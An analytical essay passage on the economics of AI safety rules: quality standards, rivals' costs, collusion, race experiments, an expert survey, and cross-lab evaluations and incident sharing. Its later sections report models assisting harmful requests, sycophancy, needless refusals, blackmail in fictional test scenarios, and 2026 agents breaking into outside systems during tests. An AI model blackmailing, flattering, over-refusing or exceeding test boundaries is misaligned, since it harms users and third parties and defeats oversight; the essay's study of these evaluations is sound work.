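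*A Dynamic Perspective on Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition* (Napel and Oldehaver, 2009) gives formulas for Valletti's case with two firms. The table applies the paper's demand and cost functions to both kinds of competition. In each column, a standard forces the low-quality firm to raise its quality 55% above the level it would have chosen. Consumer surplus is the most buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they did pay.

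| Effect of the standard | Firms set prices | Firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | +2% | +1% |
| Leader's price per unit of quality | −10% | −7% |
| Low-quality firm's price per unit of quality | −10% | +6% |
| Share of potential customers who buy | 79% to 81% | 73% to 71% |
| Leader's profit | −18% | −35% |
| Low-quality firm's profit | −31% | −28% |
| Consumer surplus | +18% | +13% |
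| Consumer surplus plus profits | +4% | −4% |

Customers as a group gain in both columns, although under quantity competition those who care least about quality pay more or stop buying. Both firms lose in both columns. When firms set prices, the low-quality firm can gain from a very mild standard, but with these functions the gain disappears before the standard has risen by 1%. Incumbents would therefore have no reason to ask for a standard if every firm survived it.

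But a firm might not survive a strict standard. In Napel and Oldehaver's model, the low-quality firm's profit reaches zero when the standard is about twice the quality it would otherwise have chosen, and the formulas don't apply beyond that point. Ronnen's favourable result also concerns a market in which the low-quality sellers stay. Both models are therefore better evidence about prices among established labs than about entry. Mario Pezzino found that when three firms compete on quantity, a standard raises average quality but still lowers total domestic welfare. That result may reverse if foreign firms can enter the market.

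Ronnen assumed that quality raises only fixed costs. Claude Crampes and Abraham Hollander showed in 1995 that prices per unit of quality need not fall if quality also raises the cost of producing each unit, as Napel and Oldehaver explain in their survey. Unless the leader's unit cost rises sufficiently faster than its rival's, the standard can widen the gap between the two products, leaving customers who care little about quality worse off. AI safety involves both fixed and per-unit costs. A lab pays for a pre-release evaluation once per model, however many customers it has, while a filter that checks every answer for dangerous content uses computing power each time.

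It isn't obvious which column of the table describes AI labs. They can cut their list prices at any time, which suggests price competition, but they have to order chips and data centres long in advance, which limits how much they can sell and looks more like quantity competition. A lab with spare capacity is probably closer to the first column, and a lab that has to ration its customers is closer to the second.

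### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explain why a large firm might support a rule that raises its own costs. They model a market with one dominant firm and many small ones that follow its price. A rule that raises the small firms' costs makes them sell less, so the dominant firm can charge more, sell more, or both. It gains if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost.

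For example, suppose the dominant firm has 60% of sales. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy 0.5% less and the small firms offer 2% more. If a rule adds $1 to the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, the dominant firm can charge about 62 cents more without losing sales. It gains from the rule as long as its average cost rises by less than that. If customers instead bought 2% less, the limit would be 29 cents. The strategy therefore works best where customers have few alternatives.

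A large firm has good reasons to prefer a cost-raising rule to a price war. In a price war it loses money until its rivals give up, and it loses money faster than they do because it sells more. It gains from a cost-raising rule immediately, even if no rival leaves. Salop and Scheffman mention mandatory product standards as a case in which excluding rivals may cost the dominant firm almost nothing, which would be true of an incumbent that already runs the required tests.

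In their model, such rules need not harm customers or even small firms. A small firm has higher costs but also sells at a higher price, so its profit may rise or fall. Customers may gain if the rule makes the product more valuable to them. If it raises costs and prices without making the product more attractive, the combined surplus of firms and customers must fall. Preventing harm to outsiders would be a separate benefit. Critics of a later version of the theory, writing in the policy magazine Regulation (1987), thought that antitrust law already handled exclusion reasonably well and that the proposed changes would create more problems than they solved.

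### How a test requirement changes the number of firms

A small invented market illustrates the effect on entry. Demand is P = 100 − Q, where P is price and Q is the total quantity sold. Each unit costs 20 to supply. Firms choose quantities, and they enter as long as their earnings cover their fixed cost. With n firms, each sells 80/(n + 1) units and earns (80/(n + 1))² before fixed costs.

If each firm has a fixed cost of 100, the market supports seven firms. Each sells 10 units at a price of 30 and earns 100 after production costs, just enough to cover its fixed cost. An eighth firm would reduce everyone's earnings to 79, so it stays out. If a test requirement raises the fixed cost to 256, only four firms can cover it, and the price rises to 36. If the firms instead pay for a shared evaluator, which cuts the added cost from 156 to 69 each, five survive.

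| | Fixed cost per firm | Firms | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test requirement | 100 | 7 | 30 | 0 | 2,450 |
| Each firm tests alone | 256 | 4 | 36 | 0 | 2,048 |
| Shared evaluator | 169 | 5 | 33.3 | 9 | 2,222 |

The four survivors gain nothing when the fixed cost is exactly 256, but they would gain if it were slightly lower. At 200, there is still no room for a fifth firm, and each of the four earns 56, compared with zero before the rule. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, prove a general version of this result. A firm that is sure to stay in the market can profit from raising everyone's fixed cost, even if its own rises by as much as its rivals' or more. Raising costs per unit, however, is usually profitable only if rivals' costs rise more than the firm's own. A firm that could set the fixed cost would raise it until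 no rivals remained. In this market, that takes a fixed cost just above 711, which leaves one firm charging 60 and earning about 889.

The firm has to be confident that a rival will leave the market and that it can stay. Seven identical firms facing a new requirement can't all be confident of that, but a lab with large cash reserves and a finished testing programme can.

An exemption for small firms could end testing altogether. Suppose that firms selling 8 units or fewer can skip the test and keep the old fixed cost of 100. If the four firms that have already paid for testing stay in the market, two exempt firms can join them. The price falls to 32.8, and about a quarter of what customers buy is untested. But the four tested firms now earn only 164 each before fixed costs, which is too little to pay for the tests on their next models. When firms choose again, each does better by staying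 small. Eight firms then sell 8 untested units each at a price of 36, so customers pay the same price as under the full requirement but lose the protection of testing.

That outcome is extreme because the firms are identical and can shrink at no cost. Real incumbents are large because they have better models or more chips, and few would give up most of their sales to avoid a test. The exemption also makes growth expensive, because a firm's ninth unit adds 156 to its costs. A requirement that increases gradually with size would avoid this jump. Lowering the cut-off doesn't necessarily help. An exemption at 6 units would have no effect, because a firm that small couldn't cover even the old fixed cost at a price of 36.

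The example leaves out the safety benefits of testing. The test requirement costs society 402, the fall in consumer surplus, so it is worth having if it prevents harm worth more than that. With the shared evaluator, it needs to prevent harm worth only 184.

Testing may also make customers more willing to buy. If each customer would pay 7.5 more for a tested product, the four firms would sell 70 units at 37.5. Customers would be exactly as well off as they were with seven untested suppliers, and each firm would earn about 50. If testing added 48 to what customers would pay, all seven firms could afford to test. A higher price after a safety rule is therefore weak evidence of harm unless customers got nothing in return.

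The pace of improvement is harder to predict. A firm that cuts its unit cost from 20 to 19 earns about 26 more if it is one of four firms and 18 more if it is one of seven, because a firm with fewer rivals sells more units and saves on each one. Each remaining firm has more reason to improve its product, but fewer firms are trying, and the example can't show which effect is stronger.

### How cooperation can spread from safety to prices and dates

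Firms often cooperate on research while competing for customers. Claude d'Aspremont and Alexis Jacquemin published the standard model of this arrangement in 1988. In it, two firms do research that lowers their costs, and part of what each learns leaks to the other. A firm acting alone has less reason to do research because its rival gets some of the benefit for free, but more reason because research helps it take sales from that rival. Firms that agree on how much research to do take both effects into account, so the agreement increases research if more than half of each firm's findings leak and reduces it if less than half do.

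An agreement on research can raise or lower prices, depending on how much of the findings leak. Suppose two firms face the demand in the entry example, and each must spend 2x² to cut its own unit cost by x. If 20% of the findings leak, the agreement raises the price from 39.4 to 42.0. If 80% leak, it lowers the price from 39.4 to 35.0. A way to stop a jailbreak is useful to almost any lab that hears about it, so the model supports joint work on safety. Labs guard their methods for making AI more capable, so an agreement covering those would be more likely to slow progress.

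An agreement on safety could also help firms fix prices. If two firms in the same market secretly hold the price at the monopoly level, each earns 800 a year. If they compete, each earns 711. A firm that breaks the secret agreement earns 900 for one year, after which both go back to competing. Cheating brings in 100 now and costs 89 in every later year, so neither firm cheats if it values a dollar next year at 53 cents or more today. The two firms might also run a safety programme worth 50 a year to each, which both know will end if one cheats. Cheating would then cost 139 in every later year. The threshold would fall to 42 cents, so some firms that would otherwise be too impatient to fix prices could do so.

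However, the threat to end the programme may not be credible. A lab that stops warning its rival about new attacks also stops receiving warnings, and an accident at the rival could lead to tougher regulation for everyone. Both labs might therefore prefer to keep exchanging warnings even after a price war had started. A paid membership with commercial benefits would be easier to withdraw.

Firms that agree on prices can have a reason to extend the agreement to research. Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal showed in 1994 that firms which agree on prices but compete in research can earn less than firms that compete on everything, because each spends heavily on research to win a larger share of the profitable market.

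A common standard can make collusion easier or harder. Napel and Oldehaver report that when firms compete on price and quality raises only fixed costs, more similar products make collusion more stable. If quality raises the cost of each unit, a standard makes collusion less stable. They find that a standard also makes collusion less stable under quantity competition, because the added cost of quality reduces the profit colluding firms can share and the high-quality firm has more to gain by breaking the agreement.

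Firms can also slow improvement without any agreement on price, if they know when their rivals will release. Suppose two labs each have a finished model. A lab saves 2 for each month it holds its model back, because the old model still sells and is cheaper to run. But if the rival releases by surprise, the lab loses 10 before it can respond. If the lab thinks there is a 30% chance of this in any month, waiting a month loses it 3 on average and saves 2, so it releases now. If a shared testing calendar shows that the rival can't launch for three months, the lab can wait almost that long without risk. The rival can make the same calculation. Either lab could still try to get ahead, but the other would see the change in the calendar and respond quickly, so the lead would be worth less.

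Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's race model also keep to a safety pause more easily when they can see each other's progress. But knowing a rival's launch date could increase corner-cutting if a lab rushes its tests to launch first. Labs can exchange test results and warnings about attacks without revealing launch dates, so a well-designed exchange would leave the dates out.

### Conditions that separate a helpful standard from an exclusionary one

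Incumbents know the most about testing, so a standard written without them might measure the wrong things. But if they have the final say, they can set it too high or too low. In Leland's model, a profession that sets its own standard sets it too high. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) finds that when sellers choose the tests for their own products, simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate, and a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for certification. Incumbents may therefore favour a demanding entry requirement and an easy test for their own next model. They can also influence a standard that someone else sets. *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell) models this by letting a firm commit to a level of quality before the standard is set.

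The cost of testing can be tied to a firm's sales or to a model's risk. A cost that rises with sales is easier on entrants, but customers may pay more. In the entry example, replacing the fixed test cost with a charge of 10 per unit would leave six firms instead of four and raise about the same amount for testing (600 instead of 624). The price would be 40 instead of 36, because firms pass a per-unit charge on to customers. Basing the requirement on risk avoids testing where there is little danger. A small developer would pay almost nothing for a harmless model, but it would have to pay the full cost of testing a model that could help make a weapon, which it may not be able to afford.

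*Who may use the tests.* A fifth firm would enter only if it could use the shared evaluator. Suppose the four incumbents keep it to themselves, so their fixed costs are 169 each while a newcomer's are 256. The newcomer would earn only 178 before fixed costs, so it would stay out. Testing would be cheaper for the incumbents, but the price would remain at 36, and each incumbent would earn 87, compared with 9 if the evaluator were open to all.

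Under a rule that requires a level of safety, a lab that reaches it sooner can release sooner, so it has a reason to improve its safety work. Under a rule that sets a date or a waiting period, a lab gains nothing by making its model safe early, and every competitor knows how long it can wait. However, a common waiting period is closer to the limits on speed that the race models support. It also resembles an agreement among competitors to withhold a product, so it is easier to defend if it ends when the tests are complete and someone other than the waiting labs decides when that is.

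## Experiments with people, and a survey of experts

In the race models, a lab takes fewer precautions when it expects its rivals to do the same. This result depends on the assumption that each lab does whatever benefits it most, but people often don't act that way. Experimenters can test the assumption on a small scale by paying people to play a game with similar incentives.

### A race between two players

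In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and paired them to play companies in a technology race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so races lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had taken more steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

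Playing Unsafe was risky only for players who won or tied. They could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. In the 60% version, for example, a winner who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

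The table compares what these rules imply for a race of average length with what people did. (The expected earnings are worked out from the rules and don't appear in the paper.)

| Maximum risk | Points each if both always play Safe | Points each if both always play Unsafe | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

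In the 10% version, two players who are always Unsafe earn slightly more than two who are always Safe, so Unsafe play there isn't clearly corner-cutting. In the other two versions, a rule requiring both players to choose Safe would have left them much better off than constant Unsafe play, yet people still chose Unsafe more than half the time. Part of the reason is that the prize goes to whoever is ahead, however narrowly. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe choice in a nine-round race wins all 100 points, and even in the 90% version that choice carries only a 10% risk of a setback.

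Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a player's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict Unsafe play. Neither prediction held. They added the 10% version afterwards, and players chose Unsafe more often in it. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison but disappears in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and risk appetite. The three versions also ran on different dates with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the players in the 10% version, 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version.

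### How players responded to each other

The paper's main findings come from an exploratory analysis, meaning one that the researchers chose after seeing the data. It covers 2,888 decisions by 338 players, from the second round on, and estimates how the previous round changed the odds of an Unsafe choice. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 50% chance means odds of 1.)

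Among players who had just played Safe and were roughly level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. A simpler regression, which averages over situations, gives a ratio of 2.3.

The preregistered regression gives a smaller ratio, about 1.3, which would take the same player from 50% to 57%. This result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057). The regression gives every pair its own baseline level of Unsafe play, so part of the larger estimate may reflect pairs whose members behaved alike throughout. But players copying each other could also cause this similarity, so it is hard to say which estimate is closer to the truth.

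The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.3 times as high for a player one step behind as for a player who was level. That result is only just significant (p = 0.048), and not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The regression that averages over situations shows no clear effect of position.

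Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race. They also built a model in which successful strategies spread. In the model, always playing Unsafe does best when the maximum risk is 10%. At 60%, players succeed by starting Unsafe and then copying the rival, and at 90% by starting Safe and then copying. The model needed a lot of random behaviour to fit what people did, but it offers one explanation of why caution might depend on how a race begins.

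Supporters of common rules can point to the finding that people facing a careful rival tended to be more careful themselves. But no version of the game included a shared standard, an audit or a binding promise, so it is an inference that a rule keeping rivals safe would reduce corner-cutting. The inference is reasonable, but players under a rule might hide their Unsafe moves, or make up for lost speed in some other way, as the labs in Gan's model do. The experiment also had no version without a rival, so it can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition and how much from the extra 1.4 points a round.

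### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In the race game, a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments in which a whole group faced one disaster and nobody won a prize for being first. They asked whether cooperation depends on how precisely people know where the danger begins. They had climate change in mind, but the question also matters for release thresholds.

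In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) found that the fear of crossing a known threshold can make cooperation almost certain, even when people don't know how bad the disaster would be. Cooperation collapsed when people didn't know where the threshold was.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested how much uncertainty about a threshold is too much. The experiment put 500 students at a German university into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid each member of the group €0.05. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15. Each player also had €20 that they couldn't spend, so nobody left out of pocket. The threshold was 150 chips in one version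 of the game. In the other four, a computer drew it at random from a range centred on 150 after everyone had contributed. Players first made non-binding pledges, then chose their contributions once.

| Threshold, in chips | Outcome for the ten groups | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided the disaster | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and the rest had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
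| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One reduced the risk by 7%, and the rest had no chance | 18% |

The sharp drop between the second and third rows is close to what the theory predicted. Suppose the others have contributed enough that one player's last expensive chip would make the group safe. Holding back that chip saves the player €0.95, which is its €1 price minus the €0.05 it would have returned. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 10 chips, the missing chip raises the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points and costs the player €1.50 on average, so contributing is better. Over a range of 20 chips, it adds only 5 points, or €0.75, so holding back is better. The saving equals the expected loss at a range of 15.8 chips.

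A release threshold can be vague because nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause a disaster, or because the written rule is loosely worded. The experiment concerns only the first kind of vagueness. If labs think the danger could begin anywhere in a wide range, each can reason that its own next release adds little to the risk, so fear of disaster alone is unlikely to hold them all back. Better safety evaluations could help by narrowing the range, but a modest improvement might change nothing. In the experiment, narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 did not save a single group.

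A more precisely written rule lets rivals and auditors tell whether a lab has crossed the line, which they need to know before they can respond. It doesn't give the lab the incentive that the students had when they knew the threshold, because crossing a written line causes no disaster by itself. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that cooperation needs enforcement when uncertainty about the danger is large, and they point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

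Their formula also depends on how much the player would lose in a disaster. If each student had stood to lose €150, the break-even range would have been about 158 chips. A lab that expected to lose everything in a disaster might therefore hold back even if the threshold were very uncertain, while one that expected the public to bear most of the damage would need to know the threshold much more precisely before holding back.

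A vague threshold still seems better than none. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which summarizes several of these experiments, groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing none.

Two features of the game limit the comparison with AI labs. The students' chips added up, so a generous player could make up for a selfish one, whereas one lab that releases a dangerous model can cause harm however careful the others are. That would make cooperation among labs more fragile. But each group of students played for real money only once, while labs deal with each other for years and can respond to a broken promise, which may make their pledges more reliable than the students' were.

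### What specialists think about competitive pressure

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 AI specialists, which recorded their opinions and did not observe labs. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. The survey ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

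The experts rated 24 risks over the following five years. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states race each other and become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, level with the highest of any risk. On average, the experts put the chance of it causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6% if governments and companies carried on as before. The estimate fell to about 7% if governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks.

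That is a large drop. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell by a similar number of points but started higher, going from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may therefore see racing as easier to reduce than some other risks. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading much into such gaps, since a risk with a higher starting estimate has further to fall and each expert may have imagined different measures. They didn't ask the experts which measures would work, so the 7% isn't evidence for shared thresholds or any other particular policy.

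The survey is limited evidence on corner-cutting because its description of competitive dynamics already stated that racing makes unsafe releases more likely. The experts rated how bad the result would be and were not separately asked whether racing has that effect. They rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, and 68 of the 272 rated this one. Nine people in the whole survey worked at frontier AI companies. The researchers add that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts. Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, is also one of the survey's many authors.

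Some of the written comments address the dispute over common rules more directly. One expert thought developers could make the race less intense with "a little bit of coordination". This expert suggested they could form a mutual insurance company, owned by the firms it insures, to police each other and set minimum standards. Another feared that incumbents would squeeze new labs through their control of computing power, exclusive supply deals and "standards capture", and added that pragmatic mitigations would target safety and leave competition alone. These are individual opinions, and the survey doesn't report how many people shared them.

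The surveyed experts assigned the greatest responsibility for addressing most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues argue that developers' voluntary action isn't enough, but they base this on earlier work, including Armstrong and colleagues' race model, so their argument isn't independent evidence for the model.

### From a £2 prize to a company worth billions

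Larger stakes have no single obvious effect on behaviour. A lab has far more to gain from winning than a player in the race game, but also far more to lose from a setback. If every amount in the game were a million times larger, a player who cared only about average earnings would make the same choices. Real decision-makers would probably be more careful about risking everything. They would also have more time to be careful, since players had two minutes for each choice and a lab can spend weeks on a release. A lab also has to deal with lawyers, investors and staff who may resign in protest.

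The harm also differs, because no one outside either game could get hurt. A lab might be more cautious than the players because its managers care about the public, or less cautious because most of the damage would fall on other people. Neither game had customers or newcomers, so these two experiments provide no evidence about prices or entry.

Laboratory experiments allow a comparison that is almost impossible to make at a real company, because nobody can rerun a product launch with more careful rivals. An experimenter could run the race game as it stands, then run it again with an auditor who checks both players at random and fines Unsafe moves. In a third version, the auditor would check only one player, which would show what happens when a rule doesn't cover a competitor. Adding a late entrant who had to pay a fixed fee for the audit would also begin to test the critics' claim.

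Such results could show the direction in which a common rule changes people's behavior and whether that effect disappears when the rule does not cover everyone. They are not enough to estimate how many extra weeks OpenAI or Google would spend on testing under a rule, since that depends on how many customers each company expects to lose by waiting.

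## Joint evaluations and incident exchange between labs since 2025

The labs' own record involves real companies with something to lose, though it lacks the controls of an experiment. In the clearest case of cooperation, OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged tests in 2025. A harder trial came in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves) broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, and it began to matter whether the labs would warn each other.

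### What OpenAI and Anthropic found in each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

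All six models were already on sale, and the testers used the same API as outside developers. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safety filters, which would have blocked many of the tests. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and some of the harmful answers might never have reached a real customer. Both labs tested what a model would try to do in difficult, invented situations, and did not try to estimate how often it would do so in ordinary use.

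Anthropic's largest test used one Claude model to simulate the user and setting, and another to score the tested model's behavior. The scores for misuse pooled about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 longer ones. The scoring model usually had no information about whose model was being tested. On most measures, o3 did as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful requests, such as planning an attack or buying illegal goods, usually after a simple request. Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear, and in extreme cases a model eventually encouraged a user's apparent delusions. Bowman and colleagues still judged that no model from either company was egregiously misaligned.

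Both labs also reported some figures:

| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | About 4% of conversations with o3, under 1% with Sonnet 4 |
| Blackmail in a fictional office | Anthropic | 9% of runs with o3, 1% with o4-mini |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined to answer up to 70% |
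| Breaking rules or lying under pressure, in 13 scenarios run 100 times each | OpenAI | Almost no difference between the two companies |

The 70% figure makes Anthropic's models look worse than they were. On one set of short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had roughly the same ratio of right to wrong answers, so the Claude models were about as accurate as o3 when they answered, but they guessed less often. OpenAI had also turned off web browsing to make the test hard, and says such questions are almost trivial for current models with browsing on.

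Flaws in each lab's testing setup made the other's models look worse. Anthropic had built its test software for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. On OpenAI's jailbreak resistance test, the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers read the answers and concluded that most of the gap came from the automatic grader, which often marked tactful refusals as failures. A shared release threshold would have the same problem unless the labs also shared the test software and the grader.

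Some tests were also harder on the models of the lab that wrote them. Anthropic designed its blackmail scenarios around known weaknesses of Claude, and OpenAI's partner in the rule-breaking tests developed most of the scenarios against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. This bias makes rankings between the companies unreliable. It is also the best argument for swapping tests, since a lab that uses only its own will mostly find the kinds of fault it already knows about.

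### Whether the exercise changed anything

Both labs report improvements after the tests. Anthropic found that its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy. OpenAI reported similar improvements in GPT-5, released in early August. But neither lab attributes a particular change in a model to the other's findings. OpenAI says the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched its own existing research priorities, which suggests it would have worked on them anyway. The benefit to the tests was clearer. Anthropic learned ways to improve its evaluations, and OpenAI concluded that standard test software would make another round easier.

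The exercise did not measure corner-cutting. The models had already been released, so no finding could have delayed a launch, and nobody recorded how much testing either lab would have done otherwise. It does show that two rival labs could exchange unflattering results without a regulator requiring it. They sent each other their findings before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which also let each lab object to what the other planned to publish.

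Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, wanted such cooperation to spread. In an interview summarized in OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*, he asked how the industry could set a standard for safety while its members compete for users and staff. Bowman and colleagues, however, expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing because they take so much logistical work, and thought that publishing test materials would reach more developers.

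That difference matters to smaller entrants, none of which took part in 2025. A company with a handful of safety staff can download a published test but may not be able to spare people for weeks of coordination with a rival. By 2026 the main proposals had shifted from labs testing each other to outside evaluators.

### Time, access and the freedom to publish

The value of an outside test depends heavily on what the lab permits. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared the terms that eight developers gave outside testers of their 2025 models. It found terms to report for five of the developers, partly from the companies' own survey answers.

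| Developer and model | Longest continuous access | Deepest access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not given | Early and pre-release versions | By testers, after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Two to three weeks | No filters and no training to refuse | By testers; needs approval if it draws on pre-release access |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three to five weeks | Filters off | Google's staff write the reports |
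| xAI, Grok-4 | Over five weeks | No filters and no training to refuse | By testers, after company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Not given | No filters and no training to refuse | By testers after release, without approval |

For Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the comparison lists no outside testing at all.

Two or three weeks may be enough for a tester to run a prepared set of questions, but that leaves little time to build new scenarios when the first results look odd, and none to check whether a fix worked. Timing also matters, because a test just before public release is too late to prevent any damage the model might already have done inside the company. OpenAI's outside tests of GPT-5 finished after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. xAI and Z.ai reported that outside tests of their models finished before wide internal deployment.

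The meaning of a negative result depends on the evaluator's access to the model. If a model refuses to help a tester with a weapon, it may be unable to help, or it may be able to but trained to refuse. Someone who finds a new jailbreak or steals the model can get past a trained refusal. Evaluators therefore ask for a version without filters or refusal training, because only that version shows what the model can do.

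A safety test can't reassure a lab that fears a rival is cutting corners if the rival can withhold or edit the report. Most developers keep some kind of veto over what testers publish. Google doesn't name its testers, and OpenAI has the final say on which parts of an outside report go into the document that accompanies a model.

The 2025 exercise did well on publication but poorly on timing, because the models had already been released. Access was mixed, since OpenAI could read and quote the Claude models' written reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out tests that needed the private reasoning of OpenAI's models.

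The case of Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is relevant to the critics' claim about entry. By its own account, Z.ai gave testers deeper access than Google did and set no limit on the number of queries. Its tester was an academy under a Chinese government ministry, so the tester's independence is open to question. Google pays its testers for their time, but opening a model to testers may cost a developer little if someone else pays for the testing. A rule requiring outside tests could therefore be cheap or expensive for a small firm, depending on who pays for them.

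The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators and giving them adequate access, information and time, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. A signatory is excused if its model is demonstrably as safe as one that has already passed, or if it can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts, an exception that helps small developers. But the summary gives no minimum time, so a lab can still argue that two weeks is adequate.

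### Evaluators inside the company

After Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring in embedded outside evaluators, who would work within a lab over a long period instead of visiting before each launch.

Embedding evaluators could solve the problem of time. It could also give rivals the early view of a lab's internal progress that helps them hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's race model. But embedding doesn't guarantee that evaluators can publish their findings. An evaluator who sees everything but needs permission to report it would reassure the lab's board more than its competitors.

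It is unclear how far either company has carried out its promise. An auditor who checks a company's controls has a narrower job than an evaluator who works with its models, so hiring the external auditor that the White House Accord calls for would not by itself fulfil the September pledges. Better evidence would be a public statement of who the evaluators are, which models they can use and what they may publish without permission.

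### The Forum's exchange and the incidents of 2026

Outsiders know little about how members of the Frontier Model Forum use their March 2025 information-sharing agreement. There is a good reason for confidentiality, since attackers could use a detailed warning about an unfixed weakness. But it also prevents outsiders from counting the warnings or checking whether the members that received them acted.

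The incidents of 2026 are the closest thing to a public test of incident exchange. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents in what was supposed to be an isolated security test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. The table adds three cases and shows how long it took others to learn of each one.

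| Incident | Date of the event | Date others learned of it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | 30 July | Three to four months for the earliest |
| Google's incident | May | About 19 September | Between three and a half and five months |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, when the government was told | 84 days |
| Hugging Face breach | 11–13 July | 16 July | Three to five days |
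| Meta's incident | August | Unclear | Can't be calculated |

Each lag has two parts, the time it takes to notice an incident and the time it takes to tell someone. An exchange between labs can shorten only the second. The Hugging Face case has the shortest lag in the table because the victim noticed the attack and announced it. Four days later, on 20 July, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. No reporting rule could have made OpenAI warn its rivals before it knew this, though better monitoring of its own tests might have helped it find out sooner.

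The dates are also a poor basis for judging the Forum, because they show only when information became public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are all members, and any of them could have warned the others privately weeks earlier. The public record doesn't show whether they did, so the exchange may have worked faster than the table suggests, or the agreement may have been in force for more than a year without producing a warning when one was needed.

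### Could a faster warning have prevented the later cases?

Prompt warnings could have reached the other companies before the later incidents. If every company had noticed its incident at once and warned the others within two weeks, news of an April incident would have arrived by the middle of May and news of Google's by the middle of June, both before the Medicare incident on 18 June. A warning about the Medicare portal would have arrived by 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

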